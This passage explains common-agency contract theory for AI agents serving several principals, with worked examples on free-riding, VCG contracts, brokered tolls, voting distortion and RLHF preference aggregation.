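A simple case shows the size of the loss. Suppose effort a costs the provider a²/2 and each of k departments values a unit of effort at 6/k, so a unit is always worth 6 in total. Department i pays a rate rᵢ per unit, with no fixed fee. The provider works until its marginal cost, a, equals the sum of the rates. Department i gains (6/k − rᵢ)a, which is largest when rᵢ = 6/k − a. Summing this over the k departments gives a = 6 − ka, so a = 6/(k + 1).

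| | Effort | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient effort | 6 | 18 |
| One department | 3 | 13.5 |
| Two departments | 2 | 10 |
| Five departments | 1 | 5.5 |

With one department, the loss is the ordinary one from limited liability. The surplus falls further with more departments because the same benefit is divided among more payers. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) derives a general formula for this kind of equilibrium. With two principals, the formula gives 5/9 of the efficient surplus in the case above, but about 85 per cent if the benefit grows only with the square root of effort.

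Fixed fees paid by the provider would remove the loss. If two departments each paid the provider 3 per unit, their full benefit, it would choose the efficient effort of 6. It would earn 36 and spend 18, so it could pay each department a fee of 9 for the contract. This works only if the provider can promise the fee and bear the risk of a bad result.

Another remedy in Bernheim and Whinston's model is a risk-neutral intermediary, such as a central purchasing office. The departments make their offers to the office, and only the office pays the provider. The office then chooses the same action that the departments would have chosen if they had cooperated. Bernheim and Whinston stress that the principals must not deal directly with the agent. If a department could still offer the provider a private bonus, the original problem would return.

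### Paying for the decision itself

Sometimes the principals can see what the agent decided, such as which supplier it chose, so they can pay for the decision instead of its uncertain result. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies this case. Each principal names a payment for every possible decision, and the agent picks the decision that earns it the most after its own costs. The principals know one another's valuations.

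Inefficient equilibria exist here too. In one example, two bidders compete for an object that the seller can divide into two parts. The best division is worth 12 in total to the two bidders, while the whole object is worth 8 to one and 7 to the other. If each bids only for the whole object, neither has a reason to bid for a part, and the seller lets the bidder who values the whole at 8 have it for 7.

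Bernheim and Whinston therefore single out "truthful" equilibria, in which differences between a principal's offers match differences in how much it values the agent's decisions. For every decision other than the equilibrium one, a truthful principal offers the amount that would leave it with the same net gain as in equilibrium, or nothing if that amount would be negative.

In the purchasing case, supplier A was worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to the three departments, and B was worth 0.4, 0.4 and 1. If the provider has no preference between the suppliers, then in the truthful equilibrium departments 1 and 2 each offer 0.1 for A and department 3 offers 0.2 for B. The provider chooses B because department 3 could break the tie by offering slightly more. This outcome is worth 1.8 in total, the most attainable, whereas the vote chose A. The departments keep 1.6 of that total and the provider collects 0.2.

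Bernheim and Whinston prove that every truthful equilibrium maximises total surplus, and that a principal always has a truthful offer among its best responses, whatever the others offer. If principals can talk to each other but can't make binding agreements, the gains they can sustain are exactly those of the truthful equilibria. Truthful offers rule out the failure in the search example if the departments can see how the provider searched. A thorough search raises each department's expected value from 0.8 to 3.2, so if the outcome were a cursory search, each would truthfully offer 2.4 for a thorough one. Their combined offer of 4.8 would exceed the thorough search's cost of 3.

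Truthful offers are still only one kind of best response, and rational principals might choose another. Boultzis (2020), in *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models*, also considers payments that directly affect the other principals. For example, when states spend money lobbying a central government, they have less left for public safety spending that would also benefit their neighbours. Such side effects can make everyone's offers wasteful, but Boultzis gives conditions under which truthful equilibria remain efficient.

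### When the principals want different tasks done

So far, more effort has helped every department. In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of an agent with several tasks, putting more effort into one task can make it harder to work on another, so a bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. If the second task is hard to measure, a strong bonus for the first can do more harm than good.

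Suppose department 1 wants x units of supplier research and department 2 wants y units of contract review. Each values a unit of its own task at 9 and the other task at nothing. The provider's cost is ½(x² + y² + xy), where the last term makes the tasks compete. If the total rates per unit are r₁ and r₂, the provider chooses

x = (4r₁ − 2r₂)/3 and y = (4r₂ − 2r₁)/3.

Raising r₂ by 1 adds 4/3 of a unit to contract review and takes 2/3 of a unit from research. A merged department would pay 4.5 per unit for each task and get 3 units of each. If department 2 could then set its own rate and raised it to 6, department 2 would get 5 units and its gain would rise from 13.5 to 15. Department 1 would get only 2 units, and its gain would fall from 13.5 to 9, so it would raise its own rate in response.

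How this contest ends depends on what the departments can put in their contracts.

| | Total rate per task | Effort per task | Departments' joint gain | Provider's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged department | 4.5 | 3 | 27 | 13.5 | 40.5 |
| Each department pays for its own task only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Each can also penalise the other task | 3 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 30 |

If each department can reward only its own task, the departments bid against each other. Effort moves closer to the efficient level of 6 per task, but the provider collects more than the whole increase in surplus. If each department can also penalise work for the other, Zuo's formula gives an equilibrium in which a department pays 6 per unit of its own task and charges 3 per unit of the other. The provider then receives a net rate of only 3 per unit for work worth 9. With k departments, each with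 its own task, the net rate is 9/(k + 1), which falls as k grows.

Avinash Dixit used this kind of conflict to explain why public agencies, which often answer to many principals, tend to have weak incentives. In the example, banning the penalties would raise total surplus from 30 to 48, but the departments would jointly gain nothing. If the tasks competed more strongly, the departments would be better off with the penalties. A third party concerned with total surplus would have to impose the ban.

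*Incentives in Common Agency* proposes contingent monitoring, in which the principals check the agent's work only under specified conditions. This can lead the agent to treat its tasks as complementary ways of earning more, so that rewarding one no longer undermines the other. The result requires the agent's risk aversion to fall fast enough as its wealth rises, so it is hard to apply to a large software provider that is already close to risk-neutral.

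### What the agent knows about the other offers

By the revelation principle, a single principal can replace any procedure with one in which the agent reports its type. When there are several principals, the agent also knows what the other principals have offered. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (Han and Xiong, 2023) calls this "market information", and a procedure in which the agent reports only its type can't use it.

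*The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) gives an example in which the agent has no private type. Each principal controls a setting that can be X, Y or Z. The entries show the gains of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent, in that order.

| | Principal 2 sets X | Principal 2 sets Y | Principal 2 sets Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 sets X | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
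| Principal 1 sets Y | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Principal 1 sets Z | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The agent has no type to report, so in a direct procedure it reports nothing and each principal fixes a setting. If both fix Y, each can gain by moving to X. The only stable pair of settings is Z and Z, which gives everybody 0.

Now let each principal allow the agent to choose between Y and Z. The agent picks Y from both menus, and everybody gets 1. If principal 2 switches to X, the agent takes Z from principal 1's menu, which earns the agent 10 and leaves principal 2 with −1. So neither principal switches. The agent doesn't pick Z in equilibrium, but if Z were removed from the menus, the equilibrium would no longer exist. With a single principal, the proof of the revelation principle removes such unused choices.

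Martimort and Stole also point out that one principal may want the agent to lie to another, and that an agent can coordinate the principals' actions by sending them related messages. Asking the agent to report the other contracts doesn't easily solve the problem, because those contracts may depend on reports about the first contract, and the descriptions then refer to each other without end. Larry Epstein and Michael Peters showed that a universal language for such reports exists, but it is too complicated for most practical uses.

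The menu theorem avoids this regress. Peters, in *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle*, and Martimort and Stole show that menus can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of more complicated procedures. In such a procedure, the agent sends messages and the principal responds. The principal can instead list every result a message could produce and let the agent choose from the list. The agent has the same options as before and can react in the same way when another principal changes its offer, so its choice conveys whatever it knows about its own type and the other offers. Peters adds that equilibria with menus can survive when principals gain access to further procedures.

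The theorem simplifies the search for equilibria but doesn't identify them. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) proposes holding all but one principal's menus fixed and working out the agent's best payoff for each outcome the remaining principal could offer. That principal then faces an ordinary problem with a single agent, and the revelation principle applies again. Solving this problem for each principal doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, because the agent may be indifferent between several combinations of choices and there may be no way to break the tie that suits every principal. The method also misses equilibria that depend on unused menu items, which Feng calls "strategic shields".

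Feng applies the method to delegation without payments, where each principal controls one part of the result. In some equilibria, one principal offers a short list of regimes and the other gives the agent full freedom within each. For instance, a federal regulator might choose among a few regimes while state agencies leave room for local adjustment.

The menu theorem assumes that principals commit to their offers. Han and Xiong show that it can fail if a principal lets the agent narrow the options and then makes the final choice itself. In their example, two principals each choose 0 or 1, and the agent's interests match principal 1's. If both choose 1, each principal gains 1. But if principal 2 is committed to 1, principal 1 can switch to 0, and then principal 1 gains 8 while principal 2 loses 8. A menu containing 1 doesn't protect principal 2, because the agent would choose 1 from it to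 benefit principal 1. If principal 2 sees the other contract and keeps the final choice, it can respond to the switch by choosing 0 too, so principal 1 has no reason to switch. Departments that can change an assistant's permissions after seeing each other's instructions are closer to this case than to the menu theorem's.

### Simple contracts when only averages are known

A menu or bonus scheme can be complicated, and its effects may depend on probabilities that the principals don't know. Zuo considers principals who know the average result of each level of effort but not how results vary around it. Each principal judges a contract by its worst case over all the ways results could vary. An affine contract pays a fixed sum plus a constant rate for each measured result. Zuo proves that any set of contracts can be replaced by a set of affine ones that leaves every principal's worst case at least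 as good.

The proof is short when there is one measured result. Suppose two departments each pay 2.5 if a quality score reaches 80 out of 100. Each then replaces its bonus with a payment that rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of 0 to 2.5 at a score of 100. If every score is either 0 or 100, the old and new contracts pay the same, so the provider makes the same effort and each department gains the same amount. The expected cost and effect of the linear contracts depend only on the average score, so they stay the same for other patterns of scores with that average, while the bonuses may do worse. The worst case under the linear contracts is therefore no worse than under the bonuses. Zuo extends the argument to several measured results, where the extremes are no longer just two points.

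This theorem compares complete sets of contracts, so it doesn't imply that the principals would keep to the affine ones. One department might gain by changing its contract once the others had adopted theirs, and an equilibrium in affine contracts may not exist. Zuo proves that one exists when the principals' benefits have constant or diminishing returns and the cost of effort follows a power rule, so that doubling all effort, for example, always multiplies the cost by the same factor. Both cost functions used above satisfy this condition, but their equilibria are the ones with free-riding and mutual penalties, so protecting each principal against the worst pattern of results doesn't make the joint outcome efficient. The theorem also allows one principal to take money from the agent as long as the payments from all principals add up to at least zero.

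### Fees, continued use and ratings

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent of a bonus is a fee paid to its provider. The provider sees the contracts and decides how much to spend, like the agent in the theoretical model. Departments are likely to free-ride when they benefit from the same spending, such as spending on a better AI model or a shared supplier search. If the provider can separate their work, it may favor the department that pays the higher rate at the expense of the other, as in the multitask example.

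Continued use can also act as a reward. If each department's renewal is worth 2.5 in profit to the provider, and both renew only after a good result, the provider has the same reason to search thoroughly as under the two bonuses. If one department renews regardless, the provider risks losing only 2.5, which isn't enough to make it search thoroughly. The provider must also believe that the departments would leave after a bad result, which it may doubt because switching providers takes time and money.

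Ratings fit the model less well. When a developer trains an agent on ratings from several users, their scores add up somewhat as bonuses do. But a user pays nothing to give a high rating and only spends time checking the work. Users may therefore free-ride on one another's checking, and those who do rate can exaggerate without paying more. Unlike a rating, department 3's offer of 0.2 in a truthful equilibrium reveals something about its valuation, because the department has to pay the 0.2.

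Some users may also find it easier than others to reward the agent. Bernheim and Whinston show that when principals differ in how easily they can do this, the truthful equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of their valuations, with the most weight on those who can reward the agent most easily. Their everyday examples include academic secretaries who work for several professors, each of whom may use favours or threats to move up the queue.

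The timing also differs. In the common agency model, the agent sees the offers before it acts, whereas ratings usually arrive afterwards and affect only later versions of the assistant. An assistant can learn from past ratings which behaviour tends to score well, but a department can't use them to make a binding offer for the current task.

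## Contracts when the principals' valuations are private

In the common agency models above, each department knows what a good supplier is worth to the others. If each department instead knows only its own valuation, and the provider's effort remains hidden, any rule for sharing the bonus has to rely on what the departments report.

### Why a department understates its valuation

The provider's cost and chances of success are the same as before, so a thorough search again requires bonuses that add up to 5. Each of two departments independently values a good supplier at either 2 or 6, with equal probability. The thorough search is efficient unless both values are 2. The company asks each department for its value, orders the thorough search if the reports justify it, and divides the bonus in proportion to the reports. The table shows the average gain of a department whose true value is 6.

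| | Other department reports 6 | Other department reports 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It reports 6 | 2.8 (its bonus share is 2.5) | 1.8 (its bonus share is 3.75) |
| It reports 2 | 3.8 (its bonus share is 1.25) | 1.2 (no bonus, cursory search) |

If the other department is honest, a department with a value of 6 gains 2.5 on average by understating it and 2.3 by reporting it honestly. But if both departments always report 2, the thorough search never happens, and either would do better to admit a value of 6. In the symmetric equilibrium, a department with the high value understates it a quarter of the time. As a result, the provider skips an efficient search in about 14 per cent of cases, and expected total surplus falls from 3.55 to about 3.26. The departments could agree on fair shares if they knew each other's valuations, but neither can tell whether a report of 2 is honest.

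### Payments that depend on the other principals' reports

In an ordinary contract, a principal's payment depends only on what the agent does or achieves. In *Principal-agent VCG contracts*, Lavi and Shamash (2022) let the payment also depend on what the other principals offer, somewhat like a price-match guarantee. The name refers to Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions, which charge each bidder for the loss its bid causes the others. Their model has several agents, the principals know one another's valuations, and payments depend directly on the agents' actions. VCG contracts have efficient equilibria in some games where ordinary contracts have none, but for any given number of principals, the worst-case welfare loss is the same under both.

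Alon, Lavi and colleagues (2021), in *Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency*, extend the idea to one agent with hidden actions and principals with private valuations. Everyone knows the agent's possible actions, their costs, the probability of each outcome and the range of possible valuations. Each principal reports a value for every outcome. The agent sees the reports and chooses an action, and each principal then pays an amount that depends on the outcome and on all the reports. In the basic version,

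payment = reported value of the outcome − (best total surplus with this principal − best total surplus without it),

where the reports determine both surpluses.

The part in brackets doesn't vary with the outcome, so a better outcome raises the agent's pay by the full increase in reported value. The agent therefore picks the action that maximises the reported surplus. An honest principal's average gain equals the part in brackets, which is what its participation adds to the surplus. A false report can't increase this gain, because it can only move the agent to an action with a lower surplus, calculated from that principal's true value and the other principals' reports.

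In the search example, two departments that each value a good supplier at 6 can attain a surplus of 6.6 together, and either could attain 1.8 alone. Each department therefore adds 6.6 − 1.8 = 4.8 to the surplus. It pays 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 if the search succeeds and receives 4.8 if the search fails. Its expected payment is zero.

| Reports | Search | Average payments by the departments | Provider's average gain |
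|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | Thorough | 0 and 0 | −3 |
| 6 and 2 | Thorough | 1.8 and 0 | −1.2 |
| 2 and 2 | Cursory | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The contract is efficient and strategyproof, and no department loses by taking part. The budget balances because all payments are made directly between the departments and the provider. But the departments pay too little to cover the cost of the search, so the provider would make a loss and refuse the contract.

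The company could add a charge to each department's payment without losing honesty or efficiency, as long as the charge doesn't depend on that department's own report. Alon and colleagues prove that average payments can't vary in any other way when each principal's range of possible valuations is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two valuations in it. Any efficient, strategyproof contract must then charge each principal, on average, an amount h minus the other principals' surplus from the chosen action after the agent's cost, where h may depend only on the other principals' reports.

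This rules out some combinations of properties even with a single department. Suppose the department could value a good supplier at any number from 0 upwards. There are no other reports, so h is a constant. The department pays h on average for a cursory search and h + 3 for a thorough one. Under limited liability, inducing a thorough search costs at least 4 on average, so h must be at least 1. The department would then pay at least 1 even if a good supplier were worth nothing to it, so it would rather not take part. The 1 is the provider's rent from the single-principal model. The version published in *Operations Research*, *Technical Note—Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency*, states the general result that no contract is efficient and strategyproof in every setting while also satisfying participation and limited liability.

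Such a contract exists in some settings. Alon and colleagues show that it exists exactly when, for every possible set of reports, the maximum charges to the principals add up to at least the lowest average pay that induces the efficient action. The maximum charge to each principal depends on the possible valuation at which it would gain least, because h can't vary with that principal's own report. Checking the condition requires solving only a few linear programmes for each action.

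In the example, if each department's value can lie anywhere from 2 to 6 and both report 6, each ceiling is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The departments can be charged only 3.2 of the 4 needed, so the test fails. It fails for any common range that extends to both sides of 2.5. If the range lies on one side of 2.5, the company already knows which search is efficient and doesn't need to ask.

The test is easier to pass when a department would lose something by staying out. Suppose that even a poor supplier is worth 0.4 to each department, that a good one is worth between 2 and 6 more than a poor one, and that a department that refuses to pay gets no supplier. When both departments report the highest value, the ceilings are now 2 each, which is just enough. Alon and colleagues prove more generally that the contract exists if every principal values every outcome, even the worst, at between a and 2a.

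The VCG contract also exists in some cases where ordinary contracts do badly. In one of the paper's examples, eight of ten principals would each gain 1 from an action that costs the agent nothing, while the other two each want a different, costly action. If the principals pay what they bid, there is an equilibrium in which the eight bid nothing, because none of them alone can profitably outbid the other two. Total surplus is then 1 instead of 8. The VCG contract works here because neither costly action benefits more than one principal, so no principal can shift its cost to another. A supplier search that benefits every department does not meet this condition.

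### A broker with a balanced budget

Alon and colleagues leave open how much surplus a contract can secure if it always respects participation and limited liability but gives up exact efficiency. *BROCADE* (Shi, Lavi and Zhang, 2026) studies a related question for k principals and n agents who work on one project. Each principal privately knows how much it values success. The agents' costs and the probability of success for each possible team are public. Nobody can observe which agents work, and the project fails if none do.

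A broker asks the principals for their values, announces the terms, and collects and pays money only if the project succeeds. It can exclude a principal from the benefits of success. Shi and colleagues assume that the broker has no interests of its own. Using a broker doesn't expand what contracts can achieve, because any contract with direct payments has an equivalent in which a broker passes on exactly what it collects, and vice versa. But it simplifies the design, since the designer needs to set only k + n payments instead of k × n.

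Welfare here is the total value of the principals who may benefit, multiplied by the probability of success. It does not subtract fees or the agents' costs, so it differs from both total surplus and the principals' net gain. The benchmark is the total value of all k principals multiplied by the highest probability of success that a given budget for the agents can buy.

If this budget equals the principals' total value, a strategyproof contract comes within a constant factor of the benchmark, but the fees may not cover the agents' pay. For example, suppose two principals each value success at 1 and one agent can guarantee it at a cost of 1. The contract hires the agent even if one principal reports 0, so neither principal pays anything.

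If the fees must cover the agents' pay, a strategyproof contract can fall far short of the benchmark. Suppose one principal values success at 10 and the others at nothing. A weak agent succeeds with probability 0.1 and needs a bonus of 1, while a strong agent succeeds with probability 0.9 and needs a bonus of 10. Hiring the strong agent would cost the principal its entire value. If it could get the weak agent by claiming a value of 1, it would gain 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9. A strategyproof contract must therefore deny the weak agent to a principal that reports 1 or deny the strong agent to one that reports 10. It attains nothing in the first case, and at most 1 in the second, where the benchmark is at least 9.

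Shi and colleagues use more extreme numbers to show that no deterministic contract has a finite guarantee when the benchmark's budget is at least the highest single value. Choosing the contract at random helps, but every randomized contract can still fall below 2/n of the benchmark.

The SATOSH contract has a guarantee that doesn't depend on n, but the benchmark's budget is lowered to F/4, where F is the most that a single price could collect if at least two principals had to pay it. The contract splits the principals into two groups by coin flips and works out the most that a single price could collect from each group. The smaller amount becomes the toll. The group that could pay more wins, and the toll is split equally among as many of its highest-value members as can all afford an equal share. Everyone else is excluded. The broker uses the toll to hire agents and gives them any money left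 over.

For example, suppose three departments value success at 24, 12 and 8, and one agent succeeds with probability 0.6 if it receives a bonus of at least 5. Each of these splits has probability ¼.

| Split of the departments | Toll | Who benefits and pays after success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one group | 0 | No search takes place | 0 |
| 1 against 2 and 3 | 16 | Department 1 pays 16 | 14.4 |
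| 2 against 1 and 3 | 12 | Departments 1 and 3 pay 6 each | 19.2 |
| 3 against 1 and 2 | 8 | Departments 1 and 2 pay 4 each | 21.6 |

The losing group's reports set the toll, so for any given split, a department in the winning group can't lower its fee by understating its valuation. Doing so may also lose it the benefit.

Shi and colleagues prove that the expected value is at least the benchmark divided by 4rHₖ, where Hₖ is the harmonic number 1 + ½ + … + 1/k. Hₖ limits how far the total value can exceed what the best single price collects. If no single price collects more than R, the highest value is at most R, the second highest at most R/2, and so on, so the total is at most R × Hₖ. The example reaches this limit, because no price collects more than 24 and the values add up to 44 = 24 × 11/6. The factor 4 comes from halving twice, since the winning group accounts for at least half of what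 the two groups could pay, and the toll reaches F/4 at least half the time.

The factor r is the loss from picking agents with a fast algorithm. With one agent there is nothing to pick, so r = 1 and the guarantee is 1/6 of the benchmark for two principals, about 14 per cent for three and 8.5 per cent for ten. With many agents, the published proof gives an r of more than 6,000, so the result shows how the loss grows with k but guarantees little in practice.

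In the example, F is 24, and a budget of 6 covers the agent's bonus of 5. The benchmark is 0.6 × 44 = 26.4, the guarantee is 3.6, and the contract averages 13.8. If all three values were half as large, the budget of 3 would be too small to hire the agent. The benchmark would then be zero and the guarantee empty, although the departments would still value success at 22 in total.

### Could a platform be the broker?

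Alon and colleagues suggest that online labour platforms could run such contracts, since they already set prices between workers and clients. A platform that hosts one AI agent for many clients is in a similar position, but the clients would have to share a project, such as one supplier search or one market report. The platform would also need a test of success that every client accepts, and it would have to charge for success instead of by subscription or token. It could easily withhold a market report from a client that doesn't pay, but this would waste value, because sharing the report would cost almost nothing.

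The clients would also need to know what the work costs and how likely it is to succeed. Shi and colleagues assume that both are public, but usually only the provider knows its computing costs. A provider that exaggerated them could make the broker reject work whose true costs the toll would cover.

A platform that also runs the agent profits from the toll. In the example, the agent needs a bonus of 5 but receives 16, 12 or 8, because the surplus goes to the agent. If fair coin flips decide the split, the platform earns 3.15 on average after the search cost of 3. If the platform could choose the split after reading the reports, it would always separate department 1 from the other two, collect 16 after success and earn 6.6 on average.

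Department 1 would then have a reason to lie. If it reported 11 instead of 24, the most profitable split would put department 2 against departments 1 and 3, with a toll of 12. Department 1 would pay 6 instead of 16, and its average gain would rise from 4.8 to 10.8. The contract is strategyproof only if the platform can't influence the split, so the clients would need a random draw they can verify.

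Automating the contract might help. a16z crypto's *Algorithmic contract theory and contractible contracts*, an announcement of a talk by Lavi, compares contracts that depend on other principals' contracts to smart contracts, which are programs that execute agreed payments automatically. Such a program could fix the rule and the draw in advance. But someone would still have to report whether the search succeeded, and a platform that earns the toll only after success has a reason to claim success.

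## What choices and comparisons reveal about preferences

In the purchasing vote, three honest departments with an obedient assistant still got the worse supplier because the ballots didn't record how strongly each department felt. The size of this loss depends on what the agent can observe. It may have the principals' full rankings, only their favourite options, or many choices between pairs of options. In these pairwise choices, people sometimes pick the option they like less, and those mistakes are useful to the agent.

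### Rankings without intensities

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) summarises later results for rules that use only rankings. The distortion of any such rule that doesn't randomise grows at least in proportion to m², where m is the number of options, even when utilities have a fixed scale. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, achieves this rate.

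The Borda rule, which awards points by rank, does not guarantee any fraction of the best option's total value. Suppose half the principals rank four options in the order a, b, d, c and the other half rank them c, b, d, a. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, b wins with an average of 2, against 1.5 for a and c. But if each principal values only their first choice, b is worth nothing to anyone, while a and c each have value to half the principals.

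Randomising helps, but distortion still grows at least in proportion to √m. Suppose there are 100 options and ten equally large groups of principals, each with a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these favourites a probability of 1/10 or less. Its group may value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while all other principals value every option at 0.01. The favourite is then worth 0.109 on average and any other option 0.009, so the lottery yields at most 0.019, a ratio of about 5.7. With 10,000 options, 100 groups and a value of 0.0001 in place of 0.01, the ratio is about 51.

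The agent can't avoid this by guessing which group cares most, because the rankings are the same whichever group it is. Fickinger and colleagues construct a ranking-based procedure whose distortion is at most of order √(m log m), close to the lower limit.

### Watching people choose their favourites

An assistant might learn from what its principals do instead of asking them for rankings. Fickinger and colleagues study an agent that lets the principals choose options for some rounds, then picks one option for all the remaining rounds. Each principal's utilities add up to 1, and the agent observes the principals' choices but not their utilities.

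An agent serving one principal who always chooses the best option has zero regret if it copies that principal's choices. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several principals, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because the agent learns only each principal's favourite option.

Suppose the three departments buy from one supplier each month and take turns choosing it. Departments 1 and 2 always choose A, and department 3 always chooses B. Here are two sets of utilities that would produce these choices.

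| | Mild preference for A | Strong preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Departments 1 and 2, value of A and B | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 and 0 |
| Department 3, value of A and B | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Total for A | 1.1 | 2 |
| Total for B | 1.9 | 1 |

An assistant that settles on A loses 0.8 a month in the first case, and one that settles on B loses 1 a month in the second. If it chooses at random each month, it does best by picking A with probability 5/9, which limits the expected loss to 0.44 a month in either case. After 100 months the regret is at least 44 in one of the two cases, and watching for longer doesn't help.

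### Why mistakes carry information

How often people choose something other than their favourite can reveal how much they care. Gölz and colleagues cite a model by Ioannis Caragiannis and Procaccia in which each person votes for an option with probability equal to its utility. In the first case above, departments 1 and 2 would each vote for A 55 per cent of the time and department 3 never would, so A would receive 1.1 votes on average and B 1.9. Each option's expected votes equal its total utility, so with enough such voters the better option wins.

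The Bradley-Terry model, which developers of language models commonly use, is less convenient. If a principal values option X at x and option Y at y, it prefers X in a comparison with probability

σ(β(x − y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

The parameter β measures how reliably choices follow utility. At β = 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows, mistakes become rare. The next table applies the model to the utilities in the original purchasing example, where departments 1 and 2 prefer A by 0.1 and department 3 prefers B by 1.

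| β | Departments 1 and 2 choose A | Department 3 chooses A | A's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 42% |
| 11 | 75% | almost never | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | almost never | 59% |

At β = 5, B wins most comparisons, which is the right result. At β = 20, A wins, even though everybody chooses more accurately. Department 3 already picks B nearly every time at β = 5, so a higher β can't increase its influence much. But the other two departments pick A more consistently as β rises, so each one's slight preference comes to count almost as much as department 3's strong one. As β rises without limit, the result approaches the two-to-one vote for A.

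An agent that can question the same principal many times can avoid this problem. If department 1 picks A in 62 per cent of comparisons at β = 5, the model implies a utility difference of 0.1, and the agent can add up such differences across departments. This works less well when choices are nearly deterministic. At β = 20, department 3 would pick A about once in 485 million comparisons, so in practice its answers show only that its preference is strong. People may also remember the question and repeat their first answer, so that later answers add no information. Asking each department for a score would be simpler, if the departments don't exaggerate.

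Developers who train a language model on comparisons usually have less information than this. They may have only one answer from each of many thousands of users, with no way to tell which answers come from people with similar tastes.

### From comparisons to a welfare guarantee

Gölz and colleagues prove how much welfare the agent can still guarantee in that situation, assuming that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all principals have the same β. The proof replaces the curved Bradley-Terry probability with straight lines, because applying a linear function to an average gives the same result as averaging the function's values.

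Consider one principal and plot σ(β(x − y)) − ½ against the difference x − y. From 0 to 1 the curve rises but bends downwards. It therefore lies above the chord joining its endpoints, which has slope s = σ(β) − ½, and below its tangent at 0, which has slope c = β/4. For x ≥ y this gives

s(x − y) ≤ σ(β(x − y)) − ½ ≤ c(x − y).

The next step is to find one upper limit that holds whichever option the principal prefers:

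σ(β(x − y)) − ½ ≤ cx − sy.

If x ≥ y, this follows from the tangent, because s ≤ c and y ≥ 0. If x < y, it follows from the chord with the two options swapped.

Now average over all principals. Writing W(X) and W(Y) for the average utilities of the two options,

(X's share of comparisons with Y) − ½ ≤ cW(X) − sW(Y).

If X wins at least half of these comparisons, the left side is at least zero, and so

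W(Y)/W(X) ≤ c/s = (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

An option that wins at least half its comparisons with every other option therefore has a distortion of at most c/s. There may be no such option, since majorities can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. But there is always a lottery over options that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other option or lottery. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery, and by the same inequality its distortion is also at most c/s.

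| β | Chance of choosing the worse option when utilities are 0 and 1 | Guaranteed distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.35 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 10 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest β ≈ 4.6 as an illustration, because people would then make the worst possible choice one time in a hundred. They call the resulting guarantee "quite reasonable". It doesn't depend on the number of options, whereas the loss from rankings grows without limit. But the guarantee describes the worst case for a given β, so actual losses can be much smaller. In the purchasing example with β = 20, the bound is 10, but the loss from choosing A is a factor of 1.8.

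The guarantee requires enough comparisons to estimate the winning shares accurately. The number needed rises steeply when some options are rarely compared.

### Two populations with the same data

Gölz and colleagues show that no other rule can do better with the same comparisons if each user answers only once and there are many options. Their proof uses populations that produce identical data but have different best options.

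Let β be 5. In the first population, about 20 per cent of users value option a at 1 and every other option at 0. The rest value a at 0 and every other option at 0.1. When users compare a with another option, the minority almost always chooses a, while the majority chooses it 38 per cent of the time. The minority is just large enough for a to win exactly half of these comparisons. Comparisons between any two of the other options also split evenly, because each user values those options equally.

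The second population is the same except that b takes the place of a. It also splits evenly on every pair of options, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two populations. But the best option is a in the first population and b in the second. In each, the best option is worth about 0.20 on average and each of the others about 0.08, a ratio of 2.48.

An agent choosing between two options can limit the loss by flipping a coin. With m options, there are m populations that the agent can't tell apart, each with a different best option. Any rule picks the best option with probability at most 1/m in at least one of these populations, so the smallest loss a rule can guarantee across all of them rises with m.

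| Number of options | Smallest guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 2.45 |

As the majority's utility falls from 0.1 towards zero, and the minority shrinks to keep the comparisons even, the ratio rises from 2.48 to 2.53. This equals c/s at β = 5, so the upper and lower bounds meet.

### RLHF and Nash learning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses everybody's comparisons to fit a single reward score for each response, then trains the language model to give high-scoring responses. The developer fits the scores as if all the comparisons came from one Bradley-Terry chooser, whom Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user". Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut, trains the model without a separate reward score but gives the same result in their analysis.

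Halpern and colleagues explain that this amounts to a version of the Borda voting rule. When the fit is as good as possible, the predicted share of comparisons that each response wins against a randomly drawn opponent equals the actual share. The predicted share rises with the score, so the scores rank responses by how often they win. This result assumes that each response can have its own score and that the developer draws the two responses in a comparison independently.

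The Borda winner, the response that wins most often against random opponents, may lose to the best response, so the proof above doesn't apply directly. Gölz and colleagues instead use its inequality twice. The Borda winner wins at least half its comparisons on average, so the average response in the data is worth at most c/s times as much as the winner. The best response does no better than the winner against the same opponents, so the inequality can be used again to compare the two through that average. Together, these steps limit the distortion to (c/s)², or about 5.5 at β = 4.6. For large β, they also show that the worst-case distortion is at least about β, which is twice c/s.

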